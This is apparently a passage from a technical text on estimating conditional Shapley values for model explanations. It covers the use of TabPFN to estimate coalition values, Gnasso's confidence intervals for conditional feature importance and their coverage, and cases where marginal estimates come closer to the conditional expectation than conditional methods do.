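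### Tabular foundation models

Training a separate regression for each coalition is accurate but slow, because the number of coalitions doubles with every feature. A *tabular foundation model* avoids this training. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new rows in a single pass. To estimate a coalition's value, the analyst supplies only the coalition's features, with the explained model's predictions as the outcomes.

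*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeats the earlier comparison with the same data and explained models. TabPFN, used separately for each coalition, achieved the best scores on the abalone data (1.135) and the diabetes data (0.125). On a version of the abalone data that also includes the animal's sex, it lowered the best previous score by 3.3% and reduced the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. The new times are for a GPU and the old ones for a CPU, so they give only a rough indication of the difference in speed.

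In the hardest simulated setting with normal features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. At $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.9, it also beat the generative methods, but not the Gaussian and copula methods. By default, it averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs. A single pass was almost as accurate in this setting and cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

TabPFN's results are weaker for models whose predictions change abruptly. On the census data, it scored 0.029 and took three days, while separate boosted trees scored 0.026 and took 35 days. The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse than tree-based methods in such cases, which is fair for the census data but not for the wine data. On the wine data, TabPFN's best score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separate random forests. That score came from the version with additional training on real data, which may have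 included these benchmarks. The other versions scored between 0.142 and 0.145, practically the same as assuming independence.

TabPFN can also process missing values, so it can be given the full table once, with the absent features marked as missing. With version 2.5, this scored worse than assuming independence on the diabetes, wine and census data, probably because entirely missing columns were rare in the synthetic tables used for training. Adding masked rows to the table helped considerably, especially with a separate table for each coalition size, but using TabPFN separately for each coalition was still the better choice overall.

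### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Conditional estimates usually come without a margin of error. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, derives confidence intervals for a global measure that divides the variance of the predictions among the features, as the conditional sensitivity game does. For the running example, the measure gives the same values, 4.38 and 5.46.

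The method fits a Gaussian copula on two thirds of the data and uses it to estimate coalition values for the remaining third, repeating this for each third. For each row, it calculates how much each feature reduces the squared difference between the full prediction and the coalition's value. A feature's importance is the average of these reductions over all rows, and their spread gives the standard error.

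One step needs a correction. If $\hat F$ is an average over $B$ draws, its own sampling noise inflates the squared difference $(f(x) - \hat F)^2$. On average over the data, the inflation is exactly a factor of $1 + 1/B$, so 20 draws make every importance 5% too large. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves with averages $\hat F_a$ and $\hat F_b$ and uses the product

$$\bigl(f(x) - \hat F_a\bigr)\bigl(f(x) - \hat F_b\bigr).$$

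The two sampling errors are independent, so they cancel on average.

A 95% interval should contain the true importance in 95% of repeated samples. Gnasso tested this with a linear model, five features and 500 rows. With independent features, coverage was between 91% and 96%. The next table shows the coverage for two features when they depend on each other. The last row uses data with stronger dependence at low values than at high ones, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent.

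| Dependence between the two features | Coverage, first feature | Coverage, second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| Correlation 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 73% | 68% |
| Wrong type of copula | 80% | 88% |

These percentages come from only 60 repetitions for each correlation, so differences of a few points mean little. But the decline at high correlations is clear, and larger samples did not eliminate it. The estimates remain consistent, but the standard error leaves out much of the uncertainty about the conditional distribution. Gnasso recommends reporting a joint importance for features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, or computing the standard error by resampling.

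The intervals are therefore least reliable where the choice between marginal and conditional averages matters most. In another experiment, Gnasso computed the same kind of interval for marginal and conditional importance. The model was $2x_1 + x_3$, and the unused $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The intervals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ covered the true marginal importance 90% of the time, compared with 77% and 70% for conditional importance. The true conditional importance of $x_2$ is 1.28, and the conditional method correctly found it significant in all 60 repetitions.

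The theory covers population averages. An interval for one applicant's conditional Shapley values would be harder to obtain because the estimate would depend on the few rows near that applicant.

### When the marginal estimate is closer

A poor conditional estimate can be further from the conditional expectation than a marginal estimate is. Suppose the correlation in the running example is only 0.1 and the analyst has 100 rows. Given $x_1 = 1$, the conditional expectation is 1.3 and the marginal expectation is 1. As an estimate of the conditional expectation, the marginal estimate has a root mean squared error of 0.42, including the bias of 0.3. Averaging over a window of ±0.1 uses about five rows and has a standard error of 1.4. The window has to cover about half of all rows to be as accurate as the marginal estimate. Even the Gaussian method, whose assumption is exactly right here, is only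 about as accurate as the marginal estimate.

The comparative study by Olsen and colleagues contains similar cases. When the training data was reduced from 1,000 to 100 rows, assuming independence became more competitive with the other methods. On the wine data, it scored better (0.145) than a neural network modelled on that of Frye and colleagues (0.170) and a method based on the Burr distribution (0.202). On the census data, it beat separate linear regressions and both neural networks in the study. Using one of these methods to account for correlation would have given values further from the conditional expectation, on average, than ignoring correlation.

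The estimator also adds a second black box to the explanation. A reader can trace a marginal value to a list of background rows and the model's outputs for them, but a conditional value may come from an autoencoder or a thousand regressions, whose errors the reader can't distinguish from properties of the explained model. Checking the Efficiency axiom doesn't reveal these errors, just as it doesn't reveal a poor background sample.

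As a partial check, an analyst can compute the real-data score on held-out rows for the chosen estimator and for the marginal expectation, and report both. If the conditional estimator doesn't score better, the analyst has no grounds for calling its values conditional. Even if it does, the improvement is an average over coalitions and people, and may not hold for the person whose prediction is being explained. Olsen (2023) found that the largest errors were often for the same people regardless of the method, and that many of these people were at the edges of the training data.
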